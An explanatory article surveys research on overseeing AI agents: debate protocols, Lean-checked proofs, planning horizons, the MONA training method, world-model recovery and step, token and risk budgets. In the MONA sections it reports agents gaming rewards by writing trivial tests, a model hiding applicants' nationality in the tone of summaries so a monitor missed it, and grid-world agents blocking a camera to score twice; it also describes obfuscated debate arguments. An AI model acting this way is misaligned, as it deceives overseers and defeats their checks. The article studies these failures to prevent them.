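If both parties have carried out the same calculation, the judge can compare their intermediate results, starting with those after step 100. If these match, the dispute concerns the second half, and otherwise it concerns the first. The judge keeps halving the disputed part until reaching a step where the parties agree on the starting point but disagree on the outcome. This method can skip mistakes that were later repaired, because the results match again after the repair. It works less well for the shop's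 bug, since two competent agents could have changed different files after 100 steps without either being wrong.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. In their theoretical model, the judge could settle questions that would take far too long to check directly, but the honest debater might need an infeasible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They treat a task as a long computation in which some steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a source is trustworthy. One debater sets out the computation, the other disputes a particular step, and the human judges only that step.

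Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can win with computation that grows as a fixed power of the task's length, even against an opponent with exponentially more computation. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. "Doubly efficient" refers to these limits on the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

The proofs rest on demanding assumptions. The task has to break down into explicit steps that a person can judge one at a time, and debaters must not be able to change their earlier claims when challenged. If the steps involve chance or uncertain judgements, small changes in those judgements must not have a large effect on the final answer. The debaters must also disagree, because if they share a misunderstanding, the judge will see nothing to examine.

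The critic also has to know where the mistake is. A dishonest debater could construct a long argument whose conclusion is clearly false but whose flaw is very hard to locate, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. If the argument had 200 steps, a critic who had to guess which half contained the flaw in every round would reach the flawed step in about one of 200 disputes. A critic who chose the correct half 95% of the time would reach it in only 66% of disputes over 200 steps, and 36% over a million.

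The same three researchers proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The first debater then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim. The second debater now only has to give reasonable probabilities instead of finding the flaw. Under this protocol, an honest debater needs about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the main conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in many of the estimates.

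These theorems assume idealised debaters and do not show how well language models would debate. The results of Qi and colleagues suggest that debate between models could fail at locating the flaw, since no method they tested found the critical step in more than a quarter of long coding runs.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. In Lean, the one mathematicians use most widely, both the theorem and its proof are written as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", which exists because no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026) that only a small core of the program has to be trustworthy, and that other programs can check the same proof independently.

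A longer proof takes the computer more time to check but adds little work for a person, who doesn't need to read it. They have to check the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which are the same however long the proof is. They don't need the model's chain of thought either. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an unreleased model in October 2026, only ten of the proofs came with a summary of how the model had found them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

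The reader still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula that looks familiar may mean something unintended. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, which makes the theorem true but useless. Similarly, a proof that the shop's code meets its specification would not reveal that the specification names the wrong time zone.

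OpenAI's release contained 722 papers on 372 problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about using Lean in mathematics. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Human readers can easily miss a wrong sign in a long argument, but Lean would have rejected a complete proof containing that error. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

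Earlier in 2026, Barkallah and colleagues wrote that formalising research mathematics can take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. OpenAI's release suggests that the time required is falling quickly. But four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena noted that people had still not systematically run the tests it recommends for Lean code written by AI.

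Some of the code proves less than the paper it accompanies. According to a passage of the Xena post quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only a corollary, which is an impressive achievement in itself according to the blog, but anyone who wants to check the proof of the full conjecture still has to read the paper.

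## How far ahead an agent plans and how far ahead it is trained to look

An agent can avoid some mistakes by working out where an action leads before taking it. The number of steps it works out ahead is its planning horizon. Its training horizon, which developers choose, is how far past an action they look when rewarding it. Capping the number of steps an agent can take doesn't set either horizon. An agent that chooses one tool call at a time can still have learned, from rewards at the end of long runs, to take steps that help much later.

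### One call at a time or the whole plan first

Suppose a customer asks the web shop when an order will arrive. The agent has to look up the order, find the warehouse that holds it, get that warehouse's time zone and calculate the date. A step-by-step agent reads each result before writing the next call. An agent that plans everything first writes all four calls at once, with placeholders for the results it doesn't have yet. This plan fails if the order record lists no warehouse. A third kind of agent starts with a full plan and revises the remaining steps when a call fails.

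In May 2026, Otani and colleagues compared the first and third methods on 3,044 questions, with three attempts at each. Most questions required a series of lookups in a database of facts, and the rest required searches of Wikipedia. Both methods used the same tools, examples and models. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the methods' accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. The table shows two typical combinations and two of the three exceptions.

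| Question set | Model | Accuracy, step by step | Accuracy, full plan with revision | Input tokens, step by step relative to full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (facts) | GPT-4.1-mini | 80.6% | 80.4% | 2.7 times |
| KQA Pro (facts) | GPT-5-mini | 91.2% | 90.1% | 4.6 times |
| GrailQA (facts) | Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1% | 84.5% | 3.6 times |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | Qwen3-235B | 61.5% | 51.7% | 1.4 times |

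Full plans typically used a third to a half as many tokens as step-by-step planning. Most of the saving was in input, because a step-by-step agent has to resend the instructions, tool descriptions and history before every call. The saving was largest on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools, and smallest on HotpotQA, which has two. GPT-5-mini also produced less output with a full plan, since it otherwise generated a new chain of thought before each call, but the other three models produced more. Full plans may therefore save less money than the token counts suggest, particularly if the provider charges less for repeated input.

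Gemini's poor step-by-step results came partly from repetition. On GrailQA, it repeated a call with the same inputs on 29% of questions, compared with 2% when it wrote full plans. Otani and colleagues suspect that writing out all the remaining steps makes a model reconsider its approach, whereas a model that chooses only the next call can easily repeat one that failed.

These tasks suit full plans because the model can usually tell from the question which lookups it needs, and a failed lookup returns nothing, which triggers a request for a new plan. But if a search for Paris returned the town in Texas, no call would fail and the harness would continue with the plan, whereas a step-by-step agent would at least read the result. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to remain better for exploratory work. Fixing the shop's date bug is exploratory because an agent can't plan an edit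 to a file it hasn't found.

### A good first step into a dead end

Suppose the shop's agent has to send a parcel to an island and always chooses the cheapest next leg of the journey. A van to depot A costs £3 and a van to depot B costs £5, but only depot B has a ferry. The agent chooses depot A, and the parcel gets stuck there. Keeping the two cheapest partial routes open instead of one would also fail if a third depot without a ferry cost £4. If the agent looked one leg further ahead, it would see which depots have no ferry.

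Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved general versions of these three points in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. For any rule that ranks actions by an immediate score, there is an environment where following the rule earns nothing while another route earns an arbitrarily large reward. Keeping a fixed number of partial routes doesn't remove the problem. There are also environments where looking one step ahead finds the best route while every purely local rule earns nothing. These are worst cases, so the proofs don't show how common such environments are.

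To measure the effect, the researchers had language models answer questions by following links through a network of facts. Every network contained a path to the answer, but some links were traps that scored well at first and led away from the answer.

| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Several partial routes, ranked by immediate score | 71.9% | 11.4% |
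| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates routes three steps ahead, has a language model compare their outcomes, and uses the comparison to rate each route's first step. It then takes one step and plans again. When the researchers forced every method to take a correct first step, the methods did about equally well. When the forced first step was a trap, all of them failed. The first choice therefore explains most of the difference in performance between the methods.

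This is compatible with the findings of Otani and colleagues because the two studies use "step by step" differently. Otani and colleagues let the model consider the whole question before each call, while Wang and colleagues had it rank the next moves by their immediate appeal. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning is equivalent to this ranking, which is debatable because a model can write about later consequences before it chooses an action. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which had no special training in long reasoning.

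One result in the FLARE paper suggests that such training matters. In a text-based household game, an ordinary step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and an agent using FLARE succeeded 77.8%. A model that had learned the game through reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting reached 77.4% without explicit search. A search method similar to FLARE that committed to its whole plan scored 73.5%, which is some evidence for planning several steps ahead but taking only one before planning again.

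### When the agent's picture of the world is wrong

FLARE's simulated routes were accurate because the researchers gave it the real network of facts. Usually an agent has to use a world model to predict what its actions will do, and each prediction builds on the one before.

Planning less far ahead can then lead to better decisions, even when computation is free. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that tries every action in every situation *n* times, estimates from this how its environment works, and follows the strategy that looks best according to the estimates. They state their result in terms of discount factors, which give later rewards less weight. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, it can be rewritten as

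loss ≤ (*T* − *H*) + 2*H*² × √(*L* / 2*n*)

Here *H* is the planning horizon and *T* is the longer horizon over which results count. *L* is a logarithm that grows with the number of strategies that could turn out to be best. The first term is the performance lost by ignoring the distant future. The second is the performance lost by relying on faulty estimates, and it grows with the square of *H*.

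A longer horizon also increases the number of strategies that could be best. If only the next reward counts, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In a problem with ten situations and two actions, there are 1,024 possible strategies, and with a long enough horizon at least 256 of them could be best. With so many candidates, the agent may choose one only because errors in the estimates make it look best, which statisticians call overfitting.

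For a problem of that size, the bound at 95% confidence is lowest at a horizon of about ten steps when *n* is 10,000 and about 19 steps when *n* is 40,000, so four times as much data only about doubles the best horizon. The bound is too pessimistic for choosing a horizon, but in simulations with far less data, Jiang and colleagues also found that intermediate horizons did best and that the best horizon grew as the agent saw more examples.

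*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) compared the best planning depth with how far ahead predictions stayed accurate. The task was Acrobot, a standard control problem in which a motor has to swing up a two-part pendulum. One learned world model's predictions stayed accurate for 82 steps, and the best planning depth was 41 steps. For another model, the figures were 156 and 78. With the first model, the planner succeeded in 67% of attempts at a depth of 41 and never at 164 or more, where the predictions no longer resembled the pendulum's actual motion.

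The ratio of one half comes from two models on one task, so it is not a general rule, and the predictable range depends on how much error you tolerate. Planning to the full predictable range did slightly worse than the best depth found by trial and error, though Wang had hoped it would do better, and he rated the overall test inconclusive. The range is still useful as an upper limit on planning depth.

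Results on other control tasks also decline when a planner looks too far ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that normally looks six steps ahead and replans after every real observation. On four tasks, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, planning took more than three times as long, and results on three of the four tasks were worse than at the usual six.

An agent can also fail because it plans too few steps ahead, even if its predictions are perfect. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) had a simulated robot arm plan five steps ahead, using the simulator itself to predict the results. The arm succeeded 92% of the time when its target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was 20 steps away. The planner chose the actions that seemed to bring it closest to the target, but a good route sometimes starts by moving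 away, for example to position the gripper before grasping an object. Planning with a learned world model instead of the simulator worked almost as well for targets 20 steps away (40%), so inaccurate predictions were not the main problem.

For distant goals, replanning after new observations raised the learned model's success rate from 23% to 30%. Looking all the way to the goal raised it to 47%, and giving the planner a series of nearby subgoals raised it to 76%. The subgoals came from an expert's demonstration, which a real robot would rarely have. If someone can supply good subgoals, an agent with an unreliable world model can look only a short way ahead and still work toward a distant goal.

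Language-model agents often act as their own world models, predicting in words what each action would lead to. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes WebDreamer, a web agent that predicts the outcome of each possible action before choosing one, and performs worse as it looks further ahead. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that errors build up when language models simulate events involving several actors, and recommends using new observations to correct them.

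*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) questions whether this kind of lookahead works by prediction. It argues that the simulation mainly restates information the model already has about each option, which can improve the choice even if the predicted result is wrong. If so, more accurate predictions would not be enough to make lookahead as useful as seeing the real outcomes.

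The planning horizon can vary during a task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that sets it for each situation according to how much prediction error builds up nearby. The shop's agent could similarly plan several edits ahead in files it has read, but only one call ahead in a payment system it has never used.

### Rewarding only near outcomes

Changing how far ahead an agent plans doesn't change what it has learned to aim for. Suppose an agent writes tests for a piece of code, then writes the code. An overseer scores the tests for correctness but can't easily judge whether they cover the difficult cases. The code's score is the share of those tests it passes.

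| First step | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trivial tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the first step for the total score across all steps, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, because it takes at least two steps that earn the extra reward only in combination. The paper's method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), rewards each step only for its own score. Trivial and non-trivial tests both score 1.0, so training does not favor trivial ones.

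An agent trained only on immediate rewards might never learn to prepare for later steps. MONA therefore adds an approval score. After each step, the overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. Training adds this score to any immediate reward and uses the sum to make similar steps more or less likely. If the overseer gives higher scores for writing thorough tests, the agent learns to write them. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

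Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same scores for each step. The first setting was the coding task above, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and high measured rewards, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced better code, though its measured rewards were lower. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly at the start so that it would have room to improve, which makes the setting less realistic.

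In the second setting, a Gemini model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the monitor detected almost none of this. For example, the model praised a Welsh teacher's low debt-to-income ratio, but for an English teacher with identical finances it stressed how little disposable income was left. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

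This result also affects how far a reader can trust a model's written reasoning. Each summary reads like an ordinary assessment, and the bias shows only when a reader compares summaries of otherwise identical applications. The model hid the nationality because the reward for the final decision also shaped the summary. Pressure from the monitor was apparently not the cause, since the model still hid the nationality in a run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

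The third setting was Camera Dropbox, a simple grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. If it first blocks a camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the published data. Agents cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA, and the MONA agent did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs.

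Farquhar and colleagues also varied the training horizon in this grid world and found that longer horizons made cheating more likely. When they added random errors to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, though, some intermediate horizon gave good results without cheating. The better the overseer's foresight, therefore, the shorter the training horizon can usefully be.

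### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

An agent trained with MONA won't learn an excellent strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low score. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking by other means. They developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

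Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA removes a reward for multi-step cheating but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model could still cheat because of something it learned elsewhere in training, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. It could also cheat within one step. In the coding task, for example, it could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. For the shop, that might be one edit to the code instead of a whole day's work.

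The approval score must also not depend on actual results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. The more approval depends on results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. Avoiding this dependence is difficult for developers because results are often the most objective evidence of whether a step was useful, and the easiest to obtain.

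Good approval scores may also be hard to obtain from an automated overseer. In the grid world, Heath replaced the ideal scores with those of a small model that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. It may not have learned much, since it trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Because it usually neither cheated nor did the task as intended, the result is little evidence that learned approval prevents cheating.

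### What an agent's choices reveal about its knowledge

MONA makes an agent's plans easier to understand by limiting training to steps that an overseer finds sensible. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied another way to understand an agent, which is to infer from its choices what it has learned about its environment.

They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most *n* subgoals in sequence. On each goal, its chance of success falls short of the best possible agent's by no more than a fraction δ. They prove that anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. The error is at most

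√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals. For example, one could ask it to ensure either that at most 30 of the next 100 parcels arrive late or that more than 30 do. If the agent is competent, it will choose the goal it can more easily achieve, and repeating the question with other thresholds narrows down the probability.

If an event has a 50% chance of happening and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the estimate of that chance is within 24 percentage points of the true value for goals with 11 subgoals, and within 8 points for goals with 101. In an experiment with 20 situations and five actions, the average error fell at the predicted rate as agents became able to handle longer goals, even though the agents failed completely on some goals.

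Richens and colleagues also prove that the same can't be done for an agent that is optimal only for immediate results. Suppose such an agent always picks the courier more likely to deliver on time. It would make the same choice whether the couriers' chances were 99% and 98% or 2% and 1%, so its choices show which courier is better but don't usefully narrow down either probability.

An agent trained on near outcomes may still know a lot about the world, because the language model may have learned it before becoming an agent. The theorem shows only that such an agent *need not* have a world model. The number of subgoals measures what an agent can achieve, not how far ahead it plans or how its developers trained it, so the theorem could also apply to an agent trained with MONA if that agent were good at long tasks.

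A recoverable world model would give a person only a limited understanding of an agent. It could show what the agent's behaviour implies about the results of an action, and Richens and colleagues suggest using such models to check whether plans are safe. It wouldn't show which goal the agent is pursuing, and they point out that the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to plan. The recovered model might also leave out a rare accident that a safety reviewer is looking for, because for a one-in-a-thousand event and goals with 101 subgoals, the error could be almost five times the event's probability.

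The original proof assumes that the agent behaves deterministically and sees the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. It also describes a case where recovery fails because every situation looks the same to the agent and its goals concern only what it observes, so its best choices don't depend on how the environment works.

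Nobody could apply the method directly to the agent that fixes the shop's code, because a real codebase has far too many possible states to ask about one by one. Even the experiment's small environment has 2,000 combinations of situation, action and result. The owner could ask about a few important actions, such as deleting a table of customer addresses, but the theorem would support the answers only if the agent were competent at the long goals used to test it.

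## What a cap on steps or tokens does

Most harnesses let a developer cap the steps, tool calls, tokens or minutes in a run. A cap forces the agent to stop at a set point without changing what it learned to aim for in training. The effect depends on what the harness does at the limit and whether the model is told about the limit in advance.

### Five kinds of limit

Suppose the owner allows 40 tool calls for the delivery-date bug. With a hard stop, the harness ends the loop after the fortieth call, even if the agent has found the bug and only has to save its fix. With a forced answer, the harness disables the tools at that point and runs the model once more, so the model has to answer from what it has already found.

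The owner can also try to make the agent finish earlier by using a warning or a stated budget. The harness adds a warning to the text when the limit is near, for example after 30 calls. A stated budget appears in the prompt from the start, and the harness can update the number of calls left after each one. Developers can also train a model to stay within a budget by lowering its reward when it exceeds it. Even after such training, an agent can continue past a warning or a stated budget, so the harness also needs a hard stop or a forced answer.

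Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding*, combine warnings with a forced answer. Their agent answers questions about long videos within a limit of 125 "node executions". Both the model's turns and the tools' operations count towards the limit, so the agent can make only about 42 tool calls. At 65%, 80% and 90% of the limit, the harness adds increasingly urgent instructions to stop repeating checks and settle on an answer. When too little is left for another call, it disables the tools, so the agent has to answer.

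The researchers tested this on 217 questions that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed to answer because it kept calling tools. With warnings, the share of runs in which the agent gave no answer fell from 14.7% to zero, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%, and average token use fell by about 12%. If the agent had answered the missing questions as accurately as the others, the extra answers alone would explain about six points of the 8.8-point rise in accuracy.

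The warnings may not account for all of the improvement. Yang and colleagues say the forced answer guarantees that every run produces an answer, yet 29 of the runs without warnings used up their budget and produced none. The same piece of software handles both features, so turning off the warnings may have turned off the forced answer too.

A tight limit can also make unfinished work look like a mistake. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) tested agents that look up facts in a stored memory, and scored them against a budget of two lookups. Under a tight step limit, 38.5% of Qwen3-8B's runs ended within that budget with a wrong answer. The researchers then loosened the step limit and repeated the runs that had used exactly two lookups. Wrong answers within the budget fell to 9.6%, while 37.7% of runs went over it. Evidently, many of the wrong answers had come from runs that would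 have kept searching. But the extra searching rarely helped, since the share of correct final answers rose by only 1.7 percentage points.

### Raising the limit

*EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 102 research tasks, each a series of questions about figures and tables in scientific papers. Agents could make up to 5, 10 or 15 tool calls per question, and those that reached the limit got one more chance to answer. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 increased the share of tasks with every answer correct and sharply reduced the number of failures at the limit. Raising it from 10 to 15 made little difference. The remaining failures had other causes, such as misreading figures or not using evidence the agent had found earlier.

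This levelling-off is expected. Suppose an agent can eventually solve 60 of 100 tasks, 30 of them within 10 steps, 55 within 20 and all 60 within 40. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 steps lets the agent solve 25 more tasks, and raising it from 20 to 40 adds five. Beyond that, a higher limit only lets the agent spend longer on the 40 tasks it can't solve.

Several other tests show at least part of this pattern. *WorldBench* (2026) covers tasks in eight languages and regions, *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent must put several objects in the right places, and *Odysseys* (2026) consists of long web tasks.

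| Test | Limits | Score or success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *WorldBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10, 20, 30, 50 steps | 38.4, 47.1, 49.2, 49.5 |
| *WorldBench*, Llama 3.1 8B | 10, 20, 30, 50 steps | 6.1, 10.4, 12.5, 13.7 |
| *Learning from Trials and Errors* | 30, 50, 100 actions | 51.5, 60.0, 59.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 | 75, 100, 125, 150 node executions | 41.9, 42.9, 43.8, 42.9 |
| *Odysseys*, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100, 150, 200 steps | 44.5, 59.5, 76.5 |

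In the video test, the best and worst results differed by about four questions out of 217 and the confidence intervals overlapped almost entirely, but token use rose by 19% from the lowest limit to the highest. The warnings came earlier under the lower limits, which probably helped the agent finish in time. These questions were chosen because they tend to cause endless tool use, so the results might differ for ordinary questions.

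Opus 4.6 was still improving at 200 steps on the web tasks. Even if every run that reached that limit had succeeded, about 14% of the tasks would still have failed. In the largest group of failures, the agent collected the information but never wrote the summary or spreadsheet the task asked for.

A low limit can stop runs that are going well. In *AIChipBench* (2026), agents design chips for running AI models, with limits on time, tool calls and output tokens. In one part of the test, 489 of 1,888 attempts reached a limit before the agent submitted anything, most often the time limit. The researchers examined 43 failed attempts that ended this way on tasks where the agent received detailed feedback. In 39 of them, the design had never contained the type of bug under test or the agent had already fixed it. In another part, raising all three limits by half increased accepted designs on the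 longest tasks from 115 to 169 out of 288. Longer tasks still succeeded less often than shorter ones, so the limits explained only some of the difference.

The same limit can be generous for one model and far too low for another. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use, human solutions took about 10 steps on average and never more than 18. With a limit of 20 steps, Claude Opus 5 almost never ran out of steps, and doubling the limit raised its success rate by only 1.8 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the 20-step limit in 89% of rounds. Doubling the limit raised its success rate from 3% to 13%, but it still ran out in 44% of rounds because it spent many of the extra steps rereading files and repeating commands.

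A larger budget can reduce accuracy. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limited both the searches and the output tokens for each question. On one set of questions, the agent scored 60.5 out of 100 with two searches and 300 tokens, and 55.8 with three searches and 500 tokens. Some of this difference may be chance, though the researchers also suggest that extra searches can be redundant and make the final answer less reliable. Before each action, the software scores whether searching, splitting the question or answering is worth the searches and tokens it would use, and it gives further searches a lower score when the budget is tight. Removing this adjustment reduced accuracy more than removing any other part of the scoring.

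A limit can also be high enough that it stops only rare, very long runs. *APDMem* (Fu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) sets a 20-step limit for an agent that searches old conversations. With GPT-4.1, half of the runs took five steps or fewer and 99% took 17 or fewer, so the limit hardly affected the answers.

### Reasoning that stops halfway

A token limit can cut off a chain of thought before the model reaches a conclusion. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens four models used on mathematics problems without a limit, then allowed them only 10% to 70% of that number. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems, compared with 53% when it answered without written reasoning. With a tenth of its usual tokens, Gemini 3 Flash solved 17%, compared with 67% without reasoning. But Grok 4.1 solved 83% with a tenth of its usual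 tokens, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

The researchers suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads a model, for example by leaving it with an unchecked assumption, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the limit cut off some responses before they stated an answer, and those responses would count as wrong. A harness that has to stop a model's reasoning early should therefore reserve enough tokens for an answer and ask for one explicitly.

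Writing the reasoning as a program reduced the loss of accuracy. With half its usual tokens, Gemini solved 47% of the problems when it reasoned in code and none when it reasoned in comments in ordinary language. The researchers suggest that code may survive cuts better because of its structure. But the computer also ran the code to get the answer, so the model did not have to write out the calculation.

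### Recognising a hopeless run

A fixed limit would matter less if an agent could tell how much budget it needed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded complete runs by five models on box-pushing puzzles, questions that require searching, software bugs and simulated warehouse management. They then replayed each run and, after every turn, asked the same model to give a range for the budget it still needed or to declare the task impossible.

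In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they needed more often than they overestimated it. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks on the software bugs, but its estimated ranges contained the true amount only 30% of the time. The models also recognised failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

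Even these late judgements can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 would have saved the most, but it also gave up most often on runs that would have succeeded. The real savings would be smaller, because asking the model after every turn also uses tokens. In the search task, runs were so short that stopping early would have saved almost nothing.

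Training improved predictions of success much more than estimates of the budget. After training on the puzzles, a model with 7 billion parameters judged correctly about 90% of the time whether a run would succeed, up from 25.5%. But even with further training, fewer than half of its estimated ranges contained the budget it actually needed. An operator can therefore trust such a model's judgement that a run is hopeless more than its estimate of how many more tokens the run needs.

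### Training for different budgets

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to use whatever budget they receive. The models wrote short programs to operate simulated apps. Each task had a randomly chosen budget of steps, tool calls or tokens, and the harness showed the model the total and remaining budget at every turn.

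Stating the budget was not enough by itself. With a limit of 36 steps, the larger untrained model completed only 37% of tasks within it, and the smaller one 19%. Training them to complete tasks helped, but without a penalty for going over budget they still often did so. Models did best when their training reward was reduced for going over, and these models also did better with budgets they had not seen in training and on a different set of tasks. None of them always stayed within budget, so a harness would still have to enforce the limit. Larger models may make better use of a stated budget without this training. Lamb and colleagues cite earlier work in which stating the budget helped large models that also used planning and checking strategies.

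The penalty for exceeding a budget affects what a model learns. One method lets a training run continue past the budget but gives it no reward. On average, the resulting models came within 3.3 percentage points of the best method at each budget, compared with 7.6 points for models whose training runs stopped at the limit. Lamb and colleagues suggest that a model learns from getting no reward for its overlong attempts. Giving a negative reward whenever a run exceeded the budget usually made models comply best with the budget but succeed less often, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit.

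### Do limits make an agent safer?

A step limit reduces the chance that something goes wrong in one run. Suppose each tool call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing serious damage. The chance of at least one accident is about 4% over 40 calls and about 33% over 400. But if the owner finishes the job by running the agent ten times, for 40 calls each, the total chance is 33% again. The limit helps only if someone checks the work between runs or if the agent does less overall.

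A limit on steps also doesn't limit actions, because one step can contain many of them. The trained models of Lamb and colleagues learned to put several tool calls into one program, as their prompt encouraged. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. At those rates, the smaller budget allows about 19 calls and the larger about 50, so the number of calls falls by somewhat less than the number of steps in percentage terms. In principle, the number of calls has no upper bound, since a single program with a loop could email every customer of the shop. The harness can prevent this by limiting the number of calls a program makes as it runs.

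Even a limit on calls doesn't limit the harm that a single call can do. An agent could read 200 order records without changing anything, or delete the only copy of the customer database in its first call, which no limit on length would prevent. Lin and colleagues distinguish the tokens an agent uses from the money, time and stock that its actions commit. A limit on spending restricts the damage more directly than a limit on steps. The harness has to block actions that nobody can undo, or ask a person before running them.

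*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a budget for the whole run that counts estimated risk instead of steps. Fixed rules check which tool a proposed action would use, whether it would handle private data and whether it would send anything outside the system. A language model then rates the action in context. Because the same action can have different outcomes, the software samples several possible outputs and gives the most weight to the riskiest ones.

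If the resulting risk exceeds the remaining budget, the software rejects the action and has the agent try another. After several rejections, it ends the run with a safe standard reply. For example, the budget might be 20, with a risk of 0.05 for reading an order, 3 for issuing a refund and 50 for deleting the database. The agent could then read hundreds of orders or issue six refunds, but it could never delete the database.

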